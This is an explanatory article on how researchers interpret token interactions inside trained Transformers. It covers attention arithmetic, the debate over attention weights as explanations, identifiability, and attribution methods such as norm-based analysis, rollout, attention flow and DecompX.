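# Interpreting how tokens interact inside Transformer models after training

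## How tokens interact in a Transformer

A Transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it has since become the standard architecture for large language models. Its distinguishing component is attention, which copies content from one token's position to another's.

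A language model needs some way for tokens to interact because the meaning of a word often depends on other words, sometimes distant ones. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where "it" refers to the chicken. If "tired" is changed to "wide", "it" refers to the road. Training sets the numbers inside a Transformer automatically, so nobody writes down the rule a given model uses to handle such a case. Researchers who want to know the rule have to work out from the trained model which tokens interact, through which parts of the network, and with what effect on the output. They use "interaction" in two quite different senses, and telling these apart takes some knowledge of what happens inside a layer.

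### One layer, step by step

If each word is one token, the sentence "The film was not good" has five tokens. The model looks up each token's row in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. It then adds to each row a vector that encodes the token's position, because otherwise "not good" and "good not" would supply the same vectors. In the original Transformer, each vector has 512 numbers. The five resulting vectors are the rows of a matrix $X$.

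An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head multiplies $X$ by three learned matrices, and so produces a query, a key and a value vector for every position:

$$Q = XW_Q, \qquad K = XW_K, \qquad V = XW_V.$$

Queries and keys serve only to settle how much one position takes from another. The values are the content it takes. The attention equation puts the two together:

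$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{head output} = AV,$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. For this sentence $QK^\top$ is a five-by-five table. Its entry in the row for "good" and the column for "not" is the dot product of the query at "good" with the key at "not"; divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, it is the attention score for that pair. The softmax then works along each row. It exponentiates every score and divides by the row's total, which gives positive attention weights that sum to one. (The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is there for the sake of training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would leave the softmax with almost no gradient to learn from.)

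For example, suppose the scores in the row for "good" are 0 for "The", 1 for "film", 0 for "was", 2 for "not" and 1 for "good". Their exponentials are 1, 2.72, 1, 7.39 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 14.83, gives weights of 0.07, 0.18, 0.07, 0.50 and 0.18. The head's output at "good" is half the value vector from "not", plus smaller shares of the other four value vectors.

That output is short, 64 numbers in the original model, so a fourth matrix $W_O$ maps it back to the full 512. The model adds the result to the vector already at that position. This running vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Vaswani and colleagues describe joining the outputs of their eight heads end to end, then doing one large multiplication. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the arithmetic is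 the same if each head adds to the stream separately, which makes it reasonable to study one head at a time.

After attention comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feedforward network):

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2.$$

In the original Transformer, the MLP expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, shrinks the result back to 512 and adds it to the residual stream. It uses the same weights at every position but processes each position separately. Jurafsky and Martin emphasise that attention is therefore the only component that takes input from other positions. If "not" is replaced with "very", the first layer's MLP at "good" can respond to the change only through what the attention heads have carried to that position.

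With $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$ and $a^h_{ij}$ for the weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$, the whole layer is

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h \sum_j a^h_{ij}\, x_j W_V^h W_O^h, \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i').$$

(These formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling of each vector that current models apply before the attention layer and again before the MLP. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain that if one holds the scaling factor constant, the neighbouring weights can absorb the operation. In a real run the factor does vary with the input.)

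Models stack many such layers, from 12 in small ones to 96 in the largest GPT-3 model and more in some later models. After the first layer, the position of "good" also holds information from other tokens, including a substantial amount from "not". A second-layer head that attends mainly to that position moves this mixture.

### The QK part and the OV part of a head

In the formulas above, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ matter only through their product, and so do $W_V$ and $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues use this to split a head into two:

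$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i\,(W_Q W_K^\top)\,x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{content moved from } j \text{ to } i = a_{ij}\; x_j\,(W_V W_O).$$

The QK part determines where the head attends, and the OV part determines what it moves from there. For a given attention weight, what the head moves depends only on the source, so two positions that give the same weight to the same source receive the same content from it.

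Because the QK and OV parts act separately, a single head can relate the source token to the current token, and the source token to the next token, but it can't flexibly relate all three. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK part makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV part then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The same head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this type in very small models with one attention layer and no MLP.

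### From vectors to an output

After the last layer, a language model multiplies the final vector at a position by an unembedding matrix. This produces one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so analysts often work with the difference between two logits.

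Ferrando and colleagues explain that, because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit splits exactly into direct contributions from every head, every MLP and the original embedding. This does not split the logit by token, because each component's contribution may depend on several tokens at once.

A left-to-right language model such as GPT must not be able to copy the token it is predicting. It therefore sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. "Good" can receive content from an earlier "not", but not the other way round. In the sentence about the chicken, "it" can receive nothing from "tired", so the model can only combine the two at "tired" or a later position.

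Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, removed that restriction. In their model every position attends to both sides. Since ordinary next-word prediction would then be trivial, they trained it to recover hidden words: they picked 15% of the positions at random, usually put a special mask token there, and had the model predict the original. For classification they used another special token, CLS, which stands in front of every input. Its final vector, multiplied by a small matrix of class weights, gives one logit per class. (In a left-to-right model the first position could never play this role, as it receives content only from itself.)

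In a BERT sentiment classifier, whatever "not" and "good" contribute to the prediction has to reach the CLS position by the last layer, which narrows the search for how they interact. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the same arrangement but cites evidence that the CLS vector is a poor bottleneck because it discards useful information from other tokens and intermediate layers.

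### Two senses of "interaction"

Tokens can interact in two senses. The first is information transfer, in which attention moves content from one position's representation to another's. The second is a joint effect, in which two tokens together change the output by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. A joint effect is defined only in terms of outputs, so one can measure it without looking inside the network.

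To measure a joint effect for a pair of tokens, run the model four times, with both tokens hidden, with each one visible alone, and with both visible. Writing $f$ for the output, the joint effect is

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither}).$$

Suppose, to invent a case, that a classifier outputs a sentiment score in which positive numbers mean praise. It gives 0 with both words hidden, −1 for "not", +3 for "good" and −3 for "not good". If the words acted separately, their effects would add up to +2. The actual score is −3, and the joint effect is

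$$-3 - (-1) - 3 + 0 = -5.$$

Another way to see the same −5 is to ask what "not" does in each context. With "good" hidden it lowers the score by 1, and with "good" visible it lowers it by 6, from +3 to −3. The difference is the joint effect. The calculation works equally well from the side of "good", which raises the score by 3 on its own and lowers it by 2 next to "not". (With three or more tokens there are also effects that belong to no pair, and these need more masked runs.)

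Neither sense of interaction implies the other. A thought experiment from Elhage and colleagues shows how transfer can occur without a joint effect. An attention-only model is run once to record its attention weights, then run again with the weights frozen at those values. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. Suppose one head takes half its content from "slow" and half from "dull", and these shares change a sentiment score by −1 and −2. The score is 0 with neither word and −3 with both. The head has moved content from both positions, but the joint effect is $-3 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 0$. This result depends on freezing the weights. In an ordinary run, the weights in a row must sum to one, so changing one token alters the shares of the others, which can create joint effects.

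Conversely, two words can have a joint effect without exchanging any information, if a third position receives signals from both. Suppose one head moves a signal of size 1 from "not" to CLS and another moves a signal of size 1 from "good" to CLS, while "not" and "good" exchange nothing. A unit in the MLP at CLS computes $\max(0,\, a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two signals. It outputs 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, so the joint effect is 1. Both signals had to be transferred to CLS, but an analyst who inspected only the attention between "not" and "good" would miss the effect. Finding strong attention between the two words would not establish that they had a joint effect either.

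The joint effect of two words also depends on which output is measured. In a two-class model, the logit difference might be 0 with neither word, 2 with either one alone and 4 with both, so the effects are additive. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, which give a joint effect of about −0.28, due entirely to the final softmax. A reported joint effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which output the researcher measured.

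### Terms for the methods

An attribution is a number for how much a token, an attention link or a component contributed to one output. Attention weights are the most obvious candidates, but researchers dispute how much they explain. A simple attribution for a token is the output with the token minus the output without it. In the invented example, this gives −6 for "not" and −2 for "good". These add up to −8, although the two words together moved the score by only −3. The extra −5 is the joint effect, which is counted in both attributions. Any method that gives each token a single number has to assign the joint effect to one or more tokens.

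Masking here means replacing or removing chosen tokens to see how the output changes. It differs from the mask that hides later positions in a left-to-right model and from the hiding of words in BERT's training, although an analyst may use BERT's mask token as the replacement. Ferrando and colleagues warn that altered inputs can be unlike anything the model normally receives, in which case the output may reflect the unusual input as much as the loss of the token.

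Ablation tests a component much as masking tests a token. Researchers replace the output of a head, an MLP or a single unit and measure what changes. The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the component's output on some other input. Components can also have joint effects. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that if two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, but removing both changes a lot.

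Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Their example is a network trained on human-written explanations to generate a textual reason for each decision another network makes. People may find these reasons convincing even if they are unrelated to how the other network reached its decisions. Faithfulness is hard to check because there is no independent record of the model's reasoning to compare an explanation with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this as an open validation problem in which researchers rely on proxy tests with differing assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

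*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) classifies a method as post-hoc if it interprets a model after training without changing the model's design or training. Masking, ablation and reverse-engineering a trained model's mechanisms all fit this definition, although Kadem and Zheng put reverse-engineering in a separate category.

A built-in explanation is a constraint on architecture or training meant to make the model's own computation readable. For example, the coefficients in a linear model both produce the prediction and explain it.

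## What attention weights show and what they leave out

The most direct way to look for interactions is to run a model on a sentence and read its attention weights. Each head produces one table of weights per input, so the smaller standard version of BERT, with 12 layers of 12 heads, produces 144 tables per sentence. The weights show how each head mixes content from different positions, but not whether the prediction depends on that mixture.

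### What the heads in BERT attend to

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, collected all 144 attention tables for each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. Some patterns had little to do with meaning. On average, four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five others put more than half on the next token. Some heads in the lower layers typically gave no single word more than 10% of their attention.

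*What Does BERT Look At?* tests whether any attention heads follow grammar by treating each head as a crude parser that needs no training. For a given word, the head's prediction is the other word that receives the most weight. The paper scores these predictions on *Wall Street Journal* sentences with labelled grammatical relations. Many grammatically related words are close together, so it also compares each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance.

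| Relation | Best head (% correct) | Best fixed-distance rule (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Choosing the best of 144 heads for each relation inflates the heads' scores somewhat, but the rule was also given its best distance, and luck is unlikely to explain a 47-point gap on direct objects. No single head parses well overall, because the grammatical information is spread across heads. When Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the attention weights of all the heads together with ordinary word vectors, it found the right governing word 77% of the time. The same classifier reached only 30% on a BERT whose parameters, apart from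 the embeddings, were random, so the patterns come from training.

The other main finding concerns SEP, a separator token that BERT's input format places at the end of each text. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to SEP. A token that occurs twice among 128 would get about 1/64 if heads spread their attention evenly. Clark and colleagues suspected that SEP is a "no-op", a place for a head to put its attention when its function does not apply, since its weights must sum to one. For example, the head that links direct objects to their verbs mostly attends to SEP at words that are not nouns. If SEP instead collected a summary of the passage for other heads to read, the heads at SEP should attend broadly to the passage, but more than 90% of their attention goes to SEP tokens. To check the no-op explanation, Clark and colleagues computed how sensitive BERT's training loss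 is to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the sensitivity to weights on SEP is very small.

In BERT's middle layers, many of the largest attention weights are among those that affect the output least, so ranking token interactions by weight puts some of the least important ones at the top.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Clark and colleagues used attention weights to study what BERT had learned about language. Other researchers used them to show which words had led to a particular prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this second use, mostly on models that are not Transformers.

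Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer then gives each vector a weight $\alpha_t$, and the model predicts from the weighted sum. In a two-class task the logit is

$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t \;=\; \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t),$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector. In other words, the logit is a weighted average of one number per word.

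If attention weights explain predictions, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with gradients (how fast the output changes as a word's input changes, with the attention weights held fixed) and with leave-one-out scores (how much deleting the word changes the output). They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two measures rank the words identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. On IMDB film reviews, the average $\tau$ was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, it was around 0.1 for both. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the agreement with gradients on IMDB rose to 0.65. They suspected that agreement was lower with the recurrent network because its vector for word $t$, $h_t$, may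 already depend on every word in the text, so the weight on $h_t$ can't be read as the weight on word $t$ alone.

They also changed the weights directly. For each text, they shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was often tiny, even where the original weights had concentrated on one word. Then they searched, text by text, for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of 0.69, and many texts came close to it. In one negative review, the original weights concentrated on "waste", and the search found others that concentrated on "was" but gave the same output. One exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where moving the attention did change the output, probably because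 a few words in such notes are decisive.

The formula above helps explain these results. Suppose the recurrent network spreads the evidence for its prediction so evenly across the words that the per-word numbers are −2.9, −3.0 and −3.1. Then any attention weights give a logit between −3.1 and −2.9. Even when the numbers differ widely, many different sets of weights can give the same prediction. An average IMDB review has 179 words, and to keep the prediction unchanged, its 179 weights need to satisfy only two equations, one requiring that they sum to one and the other that they give the same logit.

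Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argued in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights was too easy, because it separated the weights from the part of the network that computes them and found new ones separately for every text. Such a search shows that other weights would have given the same output, but not that any trained model would produce them.

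So Wiegreffe and Pinter tried to train one. Their adversary $a$ learns to match the predictions of a base model $b$ while keeping its attention away from the base model's, by minimising

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

TVD is the distance between the predictions, KL measures how far the attention weights diverge, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. This time a single set of parameters has to work for all texts. On IMDB, the base model had an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.902, and an adversary whose attention diverged by an average of 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.69, still scored 0.905. On the diabetes task, the adversary performed about as well as the base model at a divergence of 0.409, but its F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that rival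 models exist for some tasks, but argue that searching text by text greatly exaggerates how easy they are to find.

The strongest evidence for learned attention weights in "Attention is not not Explanation" comes from an experiment that froze a trained model's weights and used them in a simple network that processes each word separately. On IMDB, this network had an F1 of 0.905 with the base model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words, and 0.700 with weights from an adversary, a model trained to match the base model's predictions using different attention weights. The base model's weights also scored highest on the diabetes task and on short film-review sentences. On a task about types of anaemia, they performed about as well as the adversary's.

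The transplant shows that the learned weights are far from arbitrary, since they usually pick out words that are informative on their own. It is weaker evidence about how the recurrent model reaches its predictions. The IMDB adversary predicts as well as the base model with weights that hurt the simple network's performance, presumably because the recurrent vectors already carry the information the adversary needs.

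Some of the datasets were also poorly suited to testing whether attention explains a model's predictions, because learned attention weights barely improved performance on them. With all attention weights fixed to be equal, the model's F1 on classifying news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Wiegreffe and Pinter remarked that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped such datasets.

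They did accept the correlation results, which Neely and colleagues later challenged on other grounds. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes their argument that poor agreement with another importance measure counts against attention only if the other measure is close to ideal, and that a range of such measures agree little among themselves. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, though they found that these two generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention. A separate test by Serrano and Smith does not rely on agreement between measures. Chaszczewicz reports their finding that removing the items with the highest gradient importance flips a model's decision sooner than removing those with the highest attention weights.

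The two sides contradict each other less than their titles do. Jain and Wallace showed that, for recurrent classifiers, a heatmap of attention is one of many that fit the same prediction, so it cannot establish which words were responsible. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights a model learns can still carry real information about the task. (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, later found something similar for one combination, a BiLSTM with additive attention, where higher weights tend to go to the vectors that are more informative about the output. The dot-product attention that Transformers use did less well.)

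### What carries over to Transformers

A Transformer has a row of weights for every position, in every head, in every layer, so results for one row in one layer may not transfer. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) repeated the shuffling on more kinds of task. They argue that in recurrent models that classify a single text, attention only scales each word's vector, like a gate, and the model can manage without it. Shuffling the weights lowered one such model's accuracy on IMDB by 5.1 points. On a task that requires comparing two sentences, accuracy fell by 41 points, from 75.7% to roughly the level of guessing among three answers. A translation model's score on BLEU, a 100-point scale of translation quality, fell from 31.3 to 1.6.

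They then shuffled the attention weights in BERT and in a translation Transformer, adding one layer at a time. Performance fell substantially on every type of task, including single-text classification, so the claim that shuffling hardly matters does not extend to these models. Shuffling several layers at once disrupts routing throughout the network, which shows that the weights matter collectively. It gives no reason to believe that any particular large weight in a heatmap matters, and the large SEP weights in BERT are examples that do not.

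A more selective intervention on left-to-right models supports the same conclusion. Dangal and Shakya (*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, 2026) added a bonus to the attention scores of all articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they suspected of relaying context through a sentence. The largest bonus increased the attention these tokens received by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. A larger LLaMA model showed some signs of harm, and in OPT the gains and losses roughly cancelled. The evidence is fairly thin, because each LLaMA model was tested with only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the extra attention only at a distance of five tokens, whereas the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. Still, replacing prepositions with a neutral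 token hurt OPT's predictions more than replacing other words did. The researchers conclude that these tokens contribute through what the model has computed at their positions, and that the amount of attention they receive is a poor guide to that contribution.

### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace found that different attention weights could give nearly the same prediction. Within each Transformer head, different weights can also give the same output, and it is possible to prove how much the weights can vary. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) call attention weights identifiable if they can be uniquely determined from the head's output.

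Let $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ be one row of attention weights for an input of $n$ tokens. The head's output at the current position is $aT$, where row $j$ of the matrix $T$ is $x_j W_V W_O$, the contribution of token $j$ before weighting. Each value vector $x_j W_V$ has $d_v$ entries, so $T$ has rank at most $d_v$. If $n > d_v$, the rows of $T$ are linearly dependent, and there are non-zero vectors $\tilde a$ with $\tilde a T = 0$. Adding $\tilde a$ to the weights doesn't change the head's output, so it doesn't change the model's output either.

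To be valid attention weights, the new weights must also sum to one and be positive. Requiring them to sum to one removes one more degree of freedom, which leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough step along $\tilde a$ keeps them positive. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, there may be very little room to move. In BERT $d_v$ is 64, so with 128 tokens each row can vary in at least 63 independent directions.

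For example, if three tokens have the scalar values 1, 2 and 3, the attention weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2. The middle token has the largest weight in the first set and the smallest in the second.

Brunner and colleagues propose projecting out the part of the weights that has no effect, and they call what remains effective attention. In the small case, both sets of weights reduce to about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These numbers no longer sum to one, and in general some can be negative, which makes them awkward to read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes an alternative projection that keeps them a probability distribution. When Brunner and colleagues applied their projection to passages like those Clark and colleagues had used, the peak of attention to SEP in the middle layers disappeared, which fits the "no-op" reading well.

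How much this undermines the reading of attention weights depends on the length of the input. BERT's raw and effective weights coincide for texts shorter than 64 tokens, so the problem doesn't normally arise for a single sentence. The proof also works backward from a head's output to the weights that could have produced it. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that this ignores whether the head could have computed those weights. Scores come from queries and keys of limited size, so the head may be unable to produce some of the alternatives, and identifiability also depends heavily on the key dimension. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly object to weights that no trained model produces. Researchers with access to the model also don't need to infer the weights, since they can record them during the run. The proof instead challenges a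 narrower claim, that the model would have behaved differently if the attention pattern had been different.

Identifiable weights can also mislead, because a large weight on a small value vector has little effect on the attention output. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that raw weights predict the effect of removing tokens less well than a measure that accounts for the size and direction of what each token supplies.

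### Do deep positions still stand for their tokens?

An attention diagram usually shows the input words along both edges, with lines between them. This is accurate enough in the first layer. In layer 8, a line from "it" to "chicken" connects two positions in the residual stream that have each taken in content from other positions over the previous seven layers. Treating those positions as the words "it" and "chicken" requires the token-continuity assumption, which is that the vector at a position still corresponds to its input token.

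Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *LLMs Explain't* after setting out to study how language models represent abstraction, for example whether some head links "Labradoodle" to "dog". They followed standard practice, extracting the attention weights from every layer and head, drawing the strongest links and comparing them with known relations between words. They then traced the residual stream, the vector at each position, and found that it quickly became a mixture of several positions. By the middle layers, its cosine similarity to the original embedding had dropped substantially. They also shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the resulting diagrams still looked linguistically structured.

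They concluded that one cannot read attention patterns as stable relations between words. (A second line of work in the paper, on predicting human-listed properties of words from their embeddings, failed for another reason: the predictions scored almost as well after they had replaced the words' true categories with random ones.)

The result with the corrupted inputs is a good reason to distrust diagrams that merely look right. It is weaker evidence against the findings of Clark and colleagues, who scored attention heads against labelled sentences and simple baselines. *LLMs Explain't* also reports its attention results without figures, so it's hard to judge how large the effects were.

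The drop in cosine similarity could also mean that a vector encodes its token differently, rather than that it has lost the token's identity. Brunner and colleagues had separated these possibilities in BERT. When they looked for the nearest input embedding in the same sentence, they could match vectors to their tokens well up to layer 4, but less and less well after that. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025), which also looks up the closest tokens, reports that from about layer 8 the vectors can no longer be interpreted through the embeddings. But when Brunner and colleagues first trained a linear map from the deep vectors back to the embeddings, they recovered 93% of tokens even at the last layer, so most of the identity was still there in a different form.

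A vector can still identify the token at its position when most of its content comes from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each hidden vector. A token's median contribution to its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. Their inputs averaged 58 tokens, so the final share is still around six times what an even split would give. In the last two layers, the original token remained the largest single contributor at about 70% of positions.

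Token continuity therefore holds in BERT to the extent that a position can usually still be matched to its word. This may be why a head as deep as layer 8 can match direct objects to verbs so reliably. But most diagrams also require the vector at each position to come mainly from that word, and this does not hold. If a layer-10 head gives a weight of 0.6 to the position of "chicken", it draws heavily on a vector to which "chicken" may have contributed only about a tenth, and the weight does not indicate where the rest came from.

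## Following information through value vectors and layers

A raw attention weight doesn't reflect the length of the vector it multiplies or which tokens supplied that vector's content. Researchers can account for both using values that the model computes in an ordinary run. The earliest methods each addressed one of these omissions. Norm-based analysis includes vector length when measuring what a single head moves, and attention rollout traces content back to its source tokens through many layers.

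### How much a head moves

An attention head adds the vector $a_{ij} f(x_j)$ from position $j$ to position $i$, where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j) = x_j W_V W_O$ (plus a bias in some models). *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring the length of this vector, $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of the weight alone. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2, and their transformed vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2. The contributions then have lengths 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the second token contributes five times as much as the first despite having a quarter of the weight.

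Such reversals matter most for BERT's separator token, SEP. On the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used, Kobayashi and colleagues found that heads which put a lot of weight on SEP tend to give it a short vector. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for SEP, −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Because the weight is multiplied by a short vector, a head can put much of its attention on SEP and add almost nothing to the residual stream. This explains how SEP could serve as the "no-op" that Clark and colleagues suspected.

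BERT also discounts common words by giving them shorter transformed vectors. A word's rarity in the training data had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its transformed vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. In a German-to-English translation model, pairing each output word with the source word that had the largest norm gave more accurate word alignments than pairing by attention weight.

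However, norm-based analysis ignores the direction of vectors. If a head moves a vector of length 0.4 from one token and the opposite vector from another, the two cancel, but the analysis still lists both as large contributions. It also covers only one layer at a time, so in deep layers it measures what comes from a position rather than from a word.

### Rollout and flow

To get from positions back to words, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, chained the attention tables of successive layers. They count a position's old vector and the attention output added to it as equal halves. With $W_l$ for layer $l$'s attention weights, averaged over heads, and $I$ for the identity matrix, they define

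$$A_l = \tfrac12 W_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1.$$

Take two tokens in a left-to-right model with two identical layers. The first token can attend only to itself. The second gives a weight of 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to itself, which after averaging with the identity becomes 0.3 and 0.7. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.51 & 0.49 \end{pmatrix}.$$

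After two layers, 0.51 of the second position comes from the first token. The second layer adds 0.3, and the other 0.21 remains from the first layer (0.3 × 0.7).

Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could pass from an input token to a deep position. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the first token reaches the second position by two separate routes of capacity 0.3 each, so its flow is 0.6. The second token's flow to its own position is 0.7. Flow therefore ranks the second token higher, whereas rollout ranks the first slightly higher. Flow values need not sum to one. The computation required grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, and *AtMan* (2023) describes it as too much for large language models.

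Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer Transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, for example after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the predicted probability. Those changes had a mean rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention in the last layer, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow. The gain was much smaller on a sentiment classifier built from DistilBERT, a smaller BERT. There they used gradients for the comparison, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

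Rollout uses only attention weights, so a large weight on SEP counts in full even when the SEP vector is short. It ignores the MLPs and the signs of contributions. In "not good", a word that lowers the sentiment score and a word that raises it both appear as positive shares. Rollout also always assumes an equal split between attention and the residual stream, whatever the actual lengths of the two vectors. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) is an example of more careful wording, since it uses "information flow" only for what the rollout matrices encode and not for the exact evolution of the hidden states.

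In left-to-right models, rollout is also biased towards early tokens. With ten layers like those in the example, the first token's share of the second position would rise to 0.97, because the first position never receives anything from elsewhere. Abnar and Zuidema had warned of this bias and recommended correcting for it. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) found that plain rollout ranked tokens worse than chance on LLaMA 2-7B. They replaced tokens with a neutral baseline, once from most to least important and once in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A good ranking gives a large positive area. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia, rollout scored −3.49 and a random ranking −0.07.

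### Carrying whole vectors through the model

The next step was to put better numbers into rollout. A method called ALTI scores each token's contribution to an attention block by how close its vector lies to the block's output, including the residual connection and normalisation, and then multiplies the scores across layers. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) object to the multiplication in *DecompX*. Each contribution is a vector with hundreds of entries, and a later layer may use some directions and discard others. Reducing the vector to one number loses the information needed to work out which directions the later layer uses.

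DecompX keeps the vectors. It writes the residual stream at position $i$ as a sum with one part for each input token $k$,

$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k},$$

and sends every part through the same operations as the whole:

- An attention head multiplies each part by its attention weight and by $W_V W_O$, and the residual connection adds the result to the part already there.
- Layer normalisation subtracts each part's own mean and divides it by the standard deviation of the whole vector.
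- In an MLP, DecompX replaces the activation function with a straight line through zero and the point where the unit actually operated. If a unit's input is $z$ and its output $g(z)$, every part of the input is multiplied by $g(z)/z$.
- Biases belong to no token, so DecompX shares them out among the parts, with more going to parts that are long and aligned with the bias.

Applying the same method to the classification layers gives one signed number per token for each class. These numbers add up exactly to the class's logit.

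An exact sum still hides joint effects. The earlier unit computes $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ from the signals for "not" and "good". When both words are present, its input is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the line has slope 1. If the bias of −1 is the only one in the layer, DecompX splits it equally and attributes 0.5 to each word. An additive unit that gave 0.5 for each word separately would get the same attributions. DecompX also takes the attention weights as given, so a word gets no credit for changing where a head attends.

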